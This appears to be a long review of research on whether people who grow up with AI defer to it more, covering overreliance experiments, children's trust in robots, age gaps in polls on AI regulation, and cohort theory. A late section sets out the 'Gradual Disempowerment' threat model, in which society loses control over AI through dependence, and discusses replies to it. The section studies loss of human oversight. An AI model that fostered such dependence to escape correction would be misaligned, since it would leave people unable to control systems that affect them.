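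All the answers were correct, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. The youngest adults' doubts were misplaced here, but they might have helped if some answers had been wrong. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some false answers to tell whether Gen Z is more discerning or only more suspicious, because a person who doubts everything would reject both good and bad advice.

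The ages also suggest that the researchers collected their data in about 2023, so even the youngest participants were probably about 17 when ChatGPT came out.

Earlier research on trust is no more consistent. In the studies that Cohn and colleagues review, younger people were more trusting of voice assistants and of chatbots that store personal data, but less trusting of a customer-service chatbot, a virtual clinician and some other automated systems. The studies differed in the machines they tested and the ages they compared, with "younger" covering anyone from teenagers to people in their forties.

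### Reasons the results might disagree

#### Knowledge of the subject

People are better able to reject wrong advice about something they know well. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw the AI's suggested label without an explanation, tutors gave wrong answers to 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and the online group to 76%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did about equally well on these questions, so the tutors' advantage appeared only when there was wrong advice to reject. Sanchez similarly found that people who had operated farm vehicles relied less on the automated alarms.

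In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, older adults were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication, and younger adults answers about cooking, travel and careers. The researchers suggest that health advice seems riskier to people who already have an illness or take several medicines. An experiment limited to one topic, such as medicines or travel, might therefore make one age group look careless.

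#### Familiarity with chatbots

In the Kobe experiment, 84% of the younger group had used a chatbot or similar AI before, compared with 12% of the older group. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that the older group may have responded to the novelty of the technology. Their statistical analysis found no effect of previous use, but only 18 of the 130 participants (nine younger people who had never used such a system and nine older people who had) could help separate the effect of age from that of experience.

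PSQH reports conflicting evidence on whether experience makes people more or less prone to automation bias. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more chances to catch its mistakes, but also sees more good answers and may stop checking. Users who never learn which answers were wrong would experience only the second effect.

If unfamiliarity makes older people more easily swayed, the gap should shrink as more of them use chatbots. The gap would then be a period effect that has reached the age groups at different times.

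#### Mental decline with age

Older people may also accept more wrong advice because they find the mental effort of evaluating it harder. The Kobe experiment only partly supports this. The younger group scored higher on all ten tests of mental ability except vocabulary. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who changed sides scored lower on nine of the ten tests than those who didn't.

But test scores did not predict which older people changed sides in the switch dilemma, where older people's answers shifted significantly more than younger people's. The scores did matter in the footbridge dilemma, but there the two age groups shifted about equally. Mental decline may have made some older people easier to persuade without being the main reason for the difference between the groups.

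Such a cause would be an age effect, so today's 20-year-olds could become more likely to accept wrong advice in their seventies, even if their attitudes to AI never changed. Population ageing would then be a bigger concern for overreliance than generational replacement.

#### Small and unusual samples

Older people who take part in experiments may not be typical of their age group. In Rovira and colleagues' car experiment, the older participants averaged 26 out of 30 on a test of computer proficiency, close to the younger group's 29. In the Kobe experiment, the older participants had already taken part in research on ageing and cognition, and all the younger ones were students. Any difference between volunteers in their seventies and university students partly reflects their education and daily lives.

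Online experiments tend to include too few older people to study. Shaw and Nave recruited many of their participants through Prolific, as Zou did for the survey of AI assistants. If Shaw and Nave's third experiment had the same mix of ages as that survey, only about 16 of its 450 participants would have been 65 or over.

Experiments with few participants can miss real differences between age groups. Suppose that 60% of young people and 70% of old people would accept a particular wrong answer. An experiment with one question per person would need about 350 people in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

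Tamura and colleagues calculated that their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 50% versus 78% or larger. Its uncertain result for changes of side is therefore weak evidence for an effect of age, and even weaker evidence against one.

### Why experiments have not separated age from cohort

By randomly choosing who receives wrong advice, experimenters can conclude that the advice caused any difference in people's answers. But an experiment carried out in a single year can't separate the effects of age and cohort any better than a single survey can, even with a larger sample or a better measure of overreliance, because experimenters can't randomly assign birth years.

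Cohn and colleagues tried to distinguish generational differences from broader age patterns by comparing statistical models that used participants' exact ages with models that grouped them into generations. For trustworthiness, the models with generations fit slightly better. But when everyone answers at about the same time, a generation is only an age band, and grouping people into bands can fit better when trust does not rise or fall steadily with age. For example, people in their fifties might trust chatbots most because of their age, and later generations might do the same when they reach their fifties.

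Repeating an old experiment would provide more information. People who were 20 at the time of the luggage experiment are now about 43. If researchers gave today's 20-year-olds and 43-year-olds the same task with the same aid, they could compare 20-year-olds born 23 years apart and see how the earlier group had changed. The identification problem would remain, because people of all ages have since become more used to automated advice. But the results could rule out some combinations of age, period and cohort effects, as repeated surveys can.

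Existing experiments offer only weak evidence about whether ageing or birth cohort explains how older adults respond to machine advice. A 70-year-old who took part in an experiment in 2003 was born in about 1933, while the average older participant in Kobe was born in about 1950. If researchers kept finding that people in their seventies were easily swayed by machines, whatever decade they were born in, ageing would be a more likely cause than cohort. But the tasks so far are too different to compare in this way, and the elderly people who screened luggage seem to have followed their machine too little.

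Researchers could test the effect of familiarity by randomly assigning older people who had never used a chatbot either to use one regularly for six months or to continue without one. Both groups, and a group of young users, would then receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If practice made the older users respond like the young ones, the original gap would probably be due to experience that people can acquire at any age.

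## Experiments with children and teenagers

The forecast is about people who grow up with AI, but almost everyone in the experiments described so far first used it as an adult or in their late teens. Ragone and colleagues (2026) note that research on what makes people trust automation has also mainly studied adults. Experiments with children can show whether they believe machines more readily than adults do and whether they notice when a machine is wrong, but not whether they will behave the same way at 30.

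### Conforming to robots

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, found that children, but not adults, gave in to a group of robots. The study used a test of social pressure that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951, in which participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is easy to see, but the rest of the group answers first and unanimously gives a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

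Sixty adults took a line-judging test alone, with three people, or with three talking robots about 58 cm tall. They made more mistakes when the people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did. Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 then took the test, either alone or with the robots. They did worse when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each round had two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The children's accuracy did not fall in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

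It isn't clear that the children believed the robots. A child can see which line is correct and still name the wrong one to avoid standing out, especially when the adult in charge treats the robots as fellow participants. That would be conformity without deference to the robots' judgment, and it might not occur when a child asks a chatbot a question at home, where there is no group. The study also didn't test children with human companions. Children are generally more open to social pressure than adults, so they might have followed three classmates even more often.

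### Choosing between a machine and a person

Psychologists often study children's trust with a *selective-trust* experiment. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects. One is always right, while the other makes mistakes, such as calling a cup a shoe. Each then gives a different name for an object the child has never seen, and the child decides whom to believe. Preschool children tend to choose the person who was right before. Researchers can replace one of the people with a machine.

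In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human naming familiar and new objects. If only one named the familiar objects correctly, the children tended to believe that one about the new objects. If both did, the children leaned towards the robot. They also thought that a human who made mistakes did things on purpose, but did not think this of a robot. Children who excuse a chatbot's errors as accidents might keep consulting it after it has misled them, though the experiment didn't test this. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* cautions that the robot's novelty may have influenced the children, and that they might respond differently to a robot in the same room.

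The youngest children seem warier of machines. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5, showing each either a robot or a human. The younger children were more willing to believe an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot, but the older ones were not. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), 3- and 4-year-olds judged voice assistants and robots by their past accuracy but trusted humans even after errors.

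By about age five, children seem to care more about whether an informant is accurate than whether it is human. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that 3-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds sided with the robot. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment that found a similar result whether the robot looked like a person or a truck.

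A five-year-old who believes an accurate robot over a mistaken adult is using good judgement, so these findings aren't evidence of overreliance. Preschoolers can also discount a speaker's confidence when that speaker has been wrong before, which is encouraging because chatbots often sound sure of wrong answers. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, an experiment with human speakers, preschoolers sided with the more confident speaker 59% of the time when they knew nothing else about either speaker, but about 40% of the time when the confident one had earlier made mistakes about familiar animals.

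But children in these experiments could recognise the mistakes because they already knew the right answers. A seven-year-old who asks a chatbot how volcanoes work usually doesn't know enough to spot a mistake in the answer.

### Children's and adults' reactions to errors

Few experiments give children and adults the same task. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) did so with 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults. Participants played eight rounds of an online game in which they guessed which of three invented words named a strange object. A partner on video, either a robot or a woman, guessed first. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and participants learned the result after each round.

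In the first round, before they knew anything about their partner's ability, about 60% of children and 80% of adults copied the partner's guess. Children were no more likely to copy the robot than the woman. After the partner's first mistake, copying fell by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ clearly from that in either group. By the last round, adults still copied 32% to 46% of the time, depending on the partner and how it reacted to its mistakes.

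This result is the opposite of what Vollmer and colleagues found, but the situations were very different. Children in the word game had no group to disagree with and got immediate proof that their partner was wrong. The comparison between children and adults also averages over human and machine partners, so 6- and 7-year-olds may simply be harder on mistakes in general. The children played with an experimenter on a video call, while the adults played unsupervised and may have cared less about the result.

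An apology made a difference to the older children, who were more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologised for its mistakes than a woman who did the same. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children may see a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere. Chatbots apologise readily when users correct them, so it would be useful to know whether children respond to these apologies the same way.

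#### When children stop treating machines as all-knowing

*Honest machines?*, a review of research on children and technology, concludes that young children readily attribute human-like feelings and intentions to machines. Older children and adults are less likely to do this, but they over-trust machines as sources of information more than young children do.

A child can therefore stop thinking of a voice assistant as a friend while becoming more confident in its answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the word game results, because an older child might expect more of a machine at first and also abandon it faster after seeing it fail.

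### Teenagers and chatbot answers

Teenagers often use chatbots for schoolwork, where mistakes can be hard to spot. In Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 each saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Four of the answers were wrong, and pupils adopted them in 75 of 144 cases (52%). In the other 69 cases, pupils had to solve the puzzle themselves, and they chose another wrong answer 47 times and the right one 22 times.

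In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) had 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 solve science problems with an early version of ChatGPT and rate each answer. The researchers separately judged whether the answers explained the science properly or were vague. Pupils gave one of the top two ratings to 71% of the vague answers and 76% of the good ones, which suggests they could hardly tell the two apart. Only 14 pupils asked a follow-up question.

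The 71% figure may overstate how gullible the pupils were. The middle rating meant that an answer was general or incomplete, so a pupil who gave it to a vague answer was right. The answers were also vague rather than false, and a pupil who accepts a thin explanation might still notice an error.

Abdelghani and colleagues found that pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging its answers. But *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which used similar tasks and much the same questionnaire with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, found no reliable link between pupils' views of AI and how they handled it. The correlation between their questionnaire scores and their marks was 0.01. Teenagers' survey answers about AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether they catch its mistakes.

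Younger pupils may also mean something different by trust, so those who tell a pollster that they trust a chatbot may not expect its answers to be true. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) asked 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 to build their own chatbots. Some of the younger pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. Older pupils were more likely to say that a trustworthy chatbot is open about its limits. Those aged 10 to 13 also made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18. This comparison involves only 24 younger and 15 older pupils, who attended different workshops, so age may not be the cause.

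None of these three studies of teenagers gave adults the same task, so they can't show that teenagers are worse than their parents at catching errors. Adults in Shaw and Nave's experiments also accepted most of the wrong answers they got from a chatbot.

### From childhood trust to adult deference

Even if children did trust machines more than adults do, they might not defer to them when they grow up. Children believe much of what parents and teachers tell them, but many argue with them as teenagers. Forecasting that today's children will defer to AI as adults requires evidence that early experience of AI has a lasting effect.

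None of the experiments described here followed the same children for years. The word game took about ten minutes, and Flanagan and colleagues say it is unclear how children would respond after longer experience. A study that followed children over time could show this, but chatbots are too new for one to have tracked their child users into adulthood. Such a study is slightly more feasible for voice assistants, since Amazon began selling its Echo speaker in late 2014 and a child who was six then is now 18. But families who bought one early probably differed from other families in income and attitudes to technology, and researchers would have to separate those influences from the effect of the speaker.

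#### A lasting habit

Early use of AI could have lasting effects. A child who always asks a chatbot first may never get used to trying alone. She may also get less practice at weighing evidence, and so reach adulthood less able to judge what a chatbot tells her, whatever her attitude to chatbots. Abdelghani and colleagues describe early adolescence as a sensitive period for forming digital habits and learning to monitor one's own thinking. *Robots versus humans*, an Asia Research News report on Li and Yow's experiment, suggests that children who have more contact with robots may come to see them as reliable sources. These conjectures are reasonable, but a habit formed at ten can also disappear when a person changes school, job or friends.

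#### Early learning of the machine's faults

Children who use chatbots a lot have more chances to catch them making mistakes. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) tested whether seeing errors makes children more careful. In the first experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 judged ten statements about animals. Half the children got only true statements, while the others got some false ones. The children then heard that all "zorpies", a kind of alien, have three eyes under their glasses, and could check up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether to believe the claim.

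Children who had heard false statements checked 6.6 zorpies on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had heard only true ones. In a second experiment, with 62 children, those who had heard more false statements checked more. Older children adjusted their checking more closely to the amount of false information.

The experiment did not involve AI. The children checked the claim straight after hearing the statements, so their caution may not have lasted. They also became cautious because they could recognise the false statements, which they did with high accuracy. If chatbots make fewer mistakes that a child can notice, the next generation may have less reason to learn caution than today's teenagers, who have used much weaker models.

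### Teaching pupils to catch errors

Schools could also teach caution directly, but two trials of this had different results. In the Estonian experiment, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned pupils to read either a short general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The table shows how often each group then followed ChatGPT's answers.

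| Text | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 |
| With limits and advice | 63% | 49% | 14 |

The longer text made pupils follow fewer right answers. They also followed fewer wrong answers, but that fall could be due to chance. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. But with only 36 pupils, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong answers followed to a rise of about 13. Pupils also spent only about four minutes on the longer text.

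Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop in which French pupils practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, and half of the suggestions left out important details. When pupils used one of these incomplete questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

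The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who remained may have been more diligent. Two days is too short to show a lasting change. Still, practice with real answers seems more promising than a page of warnings, and the results suggest that 14-year-olds can still change how they use chatbots. If the effects last, later generations' reliance on AI could depend as much on what their schools taught them as on their age when they first used a chatbot.

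## Age differences in support for regulating AI and for handing it decisions

The forecast is right only if younger people's attitudes weaken at least one of three kinds of oversight: users checking a chatbot's answers, employees reviewing AI's work, and the public demanding rules.

### Checking by users and employees

The experiments described earlier don't consistently show that younger adults follow more wrong advice than older ones. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, gives some reason to worry about young people's confidence. In Gen Z, 76% were confident that they could tell real videos from AI-made ones, compared with 35% of baby boomers. Yet 38% of Gen Z and 18% of boomers said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. Young people may share more videos, though, and older people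 may have shared AI-made videos without ever finding out.

No study covered here compares how well younger and older employees review AI's work. The closest evidence comes from the Charter survey, in which managers and executives were more willing than other staff to trust AI over their own judgement. Managers usually decide how much checking a company pays for, and a junior employee who distrusts AI may not be able to insist on a second review.

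Surveys conflict on whether young employees use AI more at work than older ones. Quinnipiac University found that 21% of employed Gen Z adults were using AI in their jobs, compared with 39% of Gen X. But Pew Research Center found that 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 29% of those aged 50–64. Pew asked whether people ever did this, so its figures include occasional use.

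Junior employees may be worse at catching AI's errors because they know less about the work, just as people recruited online accepted more wrong suggestions about tutoring than tutors did. Most would improve with experience. But if companies give AI the routine tasks beginners used to learn from, people who start work in the late 2020s could reach senior posts without knowing enough to check AI's work. This would be a lasting generational difference, and it could arise even if the younger generation were more sceptical of AI.

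### Support for regulation

Gillespie and colleagues' Melbourne study of 47 countries provides the broadest evidence that younger people's attitudes could weaken public oversight. It found that 61% of people aged 18–34 thought AI regulation was needed, compared with 70% of those aged 35–54 and 79% of those aged 55 and over. As the forecast would predict, the youngest group was the most willing to trust AI and the least likely to want it regulated, but a clear majority still wanted regulation. As with trust, part of the gap could be because younger respondents were more likely to live in emerging economies.

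American polls differ on whether support for regulating AI varies with age. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center both show almost equal support among young and old. In polls by Fox News and YouGov (2026), older people were more worried about the lack of regulation or the pace of development. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence: 72% of Voters Are Concerned* (2025) covers a question about a law that would require companies to design AI to protect constitutional rights such as free speech.

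| Poll and answer | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, March 2026: favour regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026: government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |
| Fox News, May 2026: regulating AI is urgent | 69% | 84% |
| YouGov, May 2026: AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Rasmussen, April–May 2025: support a law making AI protect constitutional rights | 71% | 88% |

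The four-point difference in the Annenberg survey could easily be due to chance, because only 213 respondents were under 30. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, the older group was three points ahead.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the way pollsters find their respondents. YouGov polls people who volunteer to answer surveys online, and its 15-point gap on the pace of AI does not appear in surveys that choose people at random. In Pew's February survey, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same at every age. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a random sample of 2,140 adults in September, in which people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over.

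Measured support for regulating AI also depends on how the question is worded. A young voter can want AI regulated without calling it urgent, and someone who thinks the government has done "too little" may want only a minor new rule. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, a wider spread than any age gap in the table.

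The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also reports some of the strongest evidence that young Americans want less oversight. Only 50% of voters aged 18–34 preferred required government review of the most capable AI models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Similarly, 74% of the young voters supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, compared with 86% of all voters. But the respondents were online volunteers, and the young ones may not have been typical of their age group. Only 41% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. Park reports that Pew's random sample from the same month showed a gap of only four points between the youngest and oldest adults. The two polls used different questions and age groups, but probably not different enough to explain such different gaps.

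#### Trusting answers while wanting rules

Quinnipiac's interviewers called random telephone numbers and asked the same people about trust, regulation and specific uses of AI. The table shows the percentage of each generation that gave each answer.

| | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers | Silent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 26 | 25 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
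| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 78 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 55 |
| The same, leaving out people who gave no answer | 86 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 86 |
| Would accept an AI program as their direct supervisor | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Support military use of AI for surveillance | 36 | 44 | 49 | 53 | 48 |

Among people who gave an answer, the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945, were as likely as Gen Z to want the government to do more to regulate AI. Their overall support looks much lower because 36% of them gave no answer.

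Gen Z adults were more likely than boomers to trust information from AI, but they were just as likely to want more regulation and much less likely to support military surveillance with AI. They opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation narrowly supported it. These answers may partly reflect how young people feel about the military, but they are evidence against the idea that young people who trust a chatbot's answers will also want AI to have more power.

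Heavy users of AI are slightly less supportive of regulating it, as would be expected if relying on AI made people less interested in controlling it. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 70% of lighter users and 71% of non-users. If use were all that mattered, support would be about 68% among adults under 30 and 69% among those 65 and over. Differences in use would therefore lower young people's support by only about a point, and other factors more than offset that reduction in this survey.

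*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were among the most likely to want AI developed carefully, but that younger voters also tended to prefer that the industry monitor itself. If that preference lasts, they could support caution but oppose the laws that would enforce it.

### Letting AI govern

Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. According to *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% would support giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy decisions, 49% opposed this and 10% were not sure. More than a third would let AI decide what rights people have, or control the world's largest militaries. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre behind the poll, said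 it showed an emerging "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans.

Giving lawmakers' power to AI would be the strongest form of deference, but the poll question encouraged people to say yes. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that pollsters first told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to an AI system. This introduction gave respondents only a reason to agree, so some may have said yes out of anger at politicians. Others may have imagined an AI far better than any that existed. Only 20% strongly supported the idea.

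The poll included nobody over 39, so it can't show that young people are more willing than older generations to be governed by AI. Within the sample, support was 48% at ages 18–24, 53% at 25–29, 36% at 30–34 and 27% at 35–39, according to Rasmussen Reports' detailed results. The pattern doesn't suggest that growing up with chatbots caused the steep drop after age 29, because people in their late twenties, who were about 22 to 26 when ChatGPT came out, were at least as supportive as people who first encountered it in their teens.

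#### Insincere answers in online polls

Some of the respondents may have answered insincerely or falsely claimed to be young. Rasmussen Reports says it surveyed people by telephone and online, but not how many it reached by each method. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* warns that polls of online volunteers attract people who rush through the questions to collect a small payment. These people disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers especially want respondents from those groups. They also tend to answer yes whatever the question.

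Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) shows how large the errors in these polls can be for adults under 30. In one Pew experiment with online volunteers, 12% of those who said they were under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In another organisation's poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

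The Heartland results have a similar pattern, with support highest among people who said they were under 30 and reaching 59% among those who said they were Hispanic. If a fifth of the respondents who claimed to be under 30 were insincere and always said yes, support among the rest would be 38% instead of 50%. That would still be well above the 27% at ages 35–39, so insincere answers might exaggerate the age difference without creating all of it.

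Quinnipiac's poll gives another reason for doubt. About two in five of the Heartland respondents under 30 said they would let AI control the world's largest militaries, but only 24% of Gen Z adults in Quinnipiac's poll supported the much smaller step of using AI to select targets. The Heartland question included a promise of fewer deaths in war, which may account for some of the difference.

#### European polls that covered all ages

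Before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain reported in *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. According to TechCentral, the university's researchers said the results were consistent across age groups.

Two years later, the university asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons supported the idea. This time, support differed greatly by age. The Korean site Mobiinside reports that more than 60% of Europeans aged 25–34 and 56% of those aged 34–44 were in favour, while most of those aged 55 and over were not.

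An age gap in 2021 might reflect younger people's greater comfort with technology in general or their lower opinion of parliaments, but it can't be an effect of chatbots that nobody had yet used. Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre in 2019, thought that year's results were probably related to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. If he was right, a government that regained young people's confidence might reduce their interest in letting algorithms govern without changing their opinion of AI.

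Differences between countries were at least as large as those between age groups. About 75% of respondents in China and 66% in Spain supported replacing some legislators with AI, while 60% in the US and 69% in the UK were opposed. The survey had 2,769 respondents across 11 countries, an average of about 250 per country, which is too few to compare age groups reliably within a country.

### From public opinion to policy

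Young people have disproportionately little influence on laws. Before a European election, Grahn pointed out in *Let young people into politics* that people aged 18 to 35 were a fifth of EU citizens but held only 6% of seats in the European Parliament, while people aged 51 to 61, also about a fifth, held 42%. Young adults are also less likely to vote in many countries, including the US.

Lower turnout among young people would make little difference to voters' support for AI regulation. Suppose a country had equal numbers of people in each of the Melbourne study's three age groups, with the same opinions as in that study. If 50% of the youngest group, 65% of the middle group and 75% of the oldest group voted, 71% of voters would think regulation was needed, compared with 70% of all adults. Legislators' ages could matter more, because a small group of legislators can block a law. But a 55-year-old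 legislator may have very different views from the average 55-year-old.

Majority support for regulating AI does not guarantee that it will happen. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans told pollsters in September that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That month, 86% told Quinnipiac University that they supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. Yet President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development, citing competition with China.

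The link may be weak partly because voters don't know which party to reward. About four in ten Americans trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI, and only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better able to handle it. Since such lopsided opinion still has a limited effect, a shift of a few points from generational replacement may matter less than how much voters care about AI compared with other issues.

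Opposition to data centres may have a more direct effect, because residents can put pressure on the local officials who approve them. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were catching up quickly, as only 41% had been opposed about four months earlier. Almost all respondents had also taken part in the earlier survey, so the increase came mainly from people changing their minds.

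People can oppose a data centre without wanting AI to be under human control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. Still, the result shows that young people's frequent use of AI hasn't made them willing to accept whatever the industry wants to build.

### Losing control through dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control of AI without ever deciding to give it up. They observe that people influence large institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore ordinary people's interests for long.

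As AI becomes able to do more of this work, institutions will need people less. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens employed, educated or content. The deliberate forms of control could also weaken if AI produced most of what voters read and most of the analysis officials rely on to make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politics, and the resulting laws could help them replace more workers. All of this could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone trusting AI more than they do now.

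A city that uses AI to assess claims for housing benefit could lose control in this way. At first, employees check every decision. The system makes few mistakes and money is short, so the city gradually gets rid of the checkers. Ten years later, nobody in the office knows how to assess a claim by hand. Residents elect a mayor who has promised to switch the system off, but doing so would leave thousands of families unable to pay their rent.

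The residents' ages and opinions of AI would make little difference. If this argument is right, the forecast's conclusion could come true even though its explanation was wrong.

#### Replies to the argument

Modern cities can't function without electricity or banks, but governments still regulate both, so dependence doesn't always mean a loss of control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because regulators can question or prosecute the people who run power companies and banks. In the benefits office, the city would need outside experts to test the system's decisions, and those experts might have to rely on another AI system for help.

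AI could also give people more influence. An assistant could read a long bill for a citizen, explain how it would affect her and help her object. People claiming benefits could use one to challenge the benefits office's mistakes. This would depend on whether the assistant served its user faithfully and whether ordinary people could afford systems nearly as good as those of governments and large companies.

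A society that saw the danger could also act in time. The city could require employees to assess a sample of claims by hand each month and give every claimant the right to appeal to a person. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, this might be difficult because human checking costs money, and companies that keep it could lose business to competitors that don't. A law requiring all companies to keep human checking would remove that disadvantage. Public attitudes would matter after all, because politicians are more likely to pass and keep such a law if voters want it.

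The argument is also mostly about the future, so there is little direct evidence on how quickly this would happen or whether it could be reversed. The small panel study described earlier suggests that people can become more dependent on AI without being enthusiastic about it, but it does not suggest that institutions will stop responding to the people they serve.

Quinnipiac asked people which source they would rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Among Gen Z adults, 2% chose the AI alone and 85% wanted both the AI and a human, about the same share as among boomers. But if hospitals came to depend on AI to read most scans and stopped training enough radiologists, patients of any age might no longer have that choice.

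## How generational replacement worked in earlier attitude changes

The forecast about AI relies on the familiar idea that public opinion changes because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Some attitudes have changed this way, but several large shifts in opinion since the 1950s happened mainly because people changed their minds. Commentators who extrapolated from the attitudes of the young have sometimes raised false alarms.

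### Ryder's theory of cohorts

In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted in 1985), the demographer Norman Ryder described how a society outlives its members through "demographic metabolism", in which new cohorts continually replace people who die. Each cohort differs from the last because schools teach it different things, its members influence one another, and it lives through different events. Ryder thought new cohorts could threaten a society's stability but also gave it a chance to transform itself.

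Ryder distinguished change *of* individuals from change *in* individuals, as Fosse and Winship (2023) explain in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*. A country can become less religious without anyone losing their faith, if devout people die and less devout people come of age. Ryder believed that differences between cohorts arose mainly this way, because people change most when young and settle after early adulthood.

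The two processes can also work against each other. Using American surveys from the early 1970s to 2019, Fosse and Winship found that people became more attached to a political party as they aged, but that later cohorts were less attached than earlier ones at the same age. The national average alone would have hidden much of both trends.

Lutz remarks that Ryder's article contains no tables and never mentions forecasting. Ryder's theory explains how a society *can* change, but a forecaster still has to show that a particular attitude lasts as people age. Schooling is easier to forecast than opinion, because few people gain or lose much schooling after 30, while people can revise an opinion at any age. Today's graduates will therefore largely determine how educated the 60-year-olds of the 2050s are.

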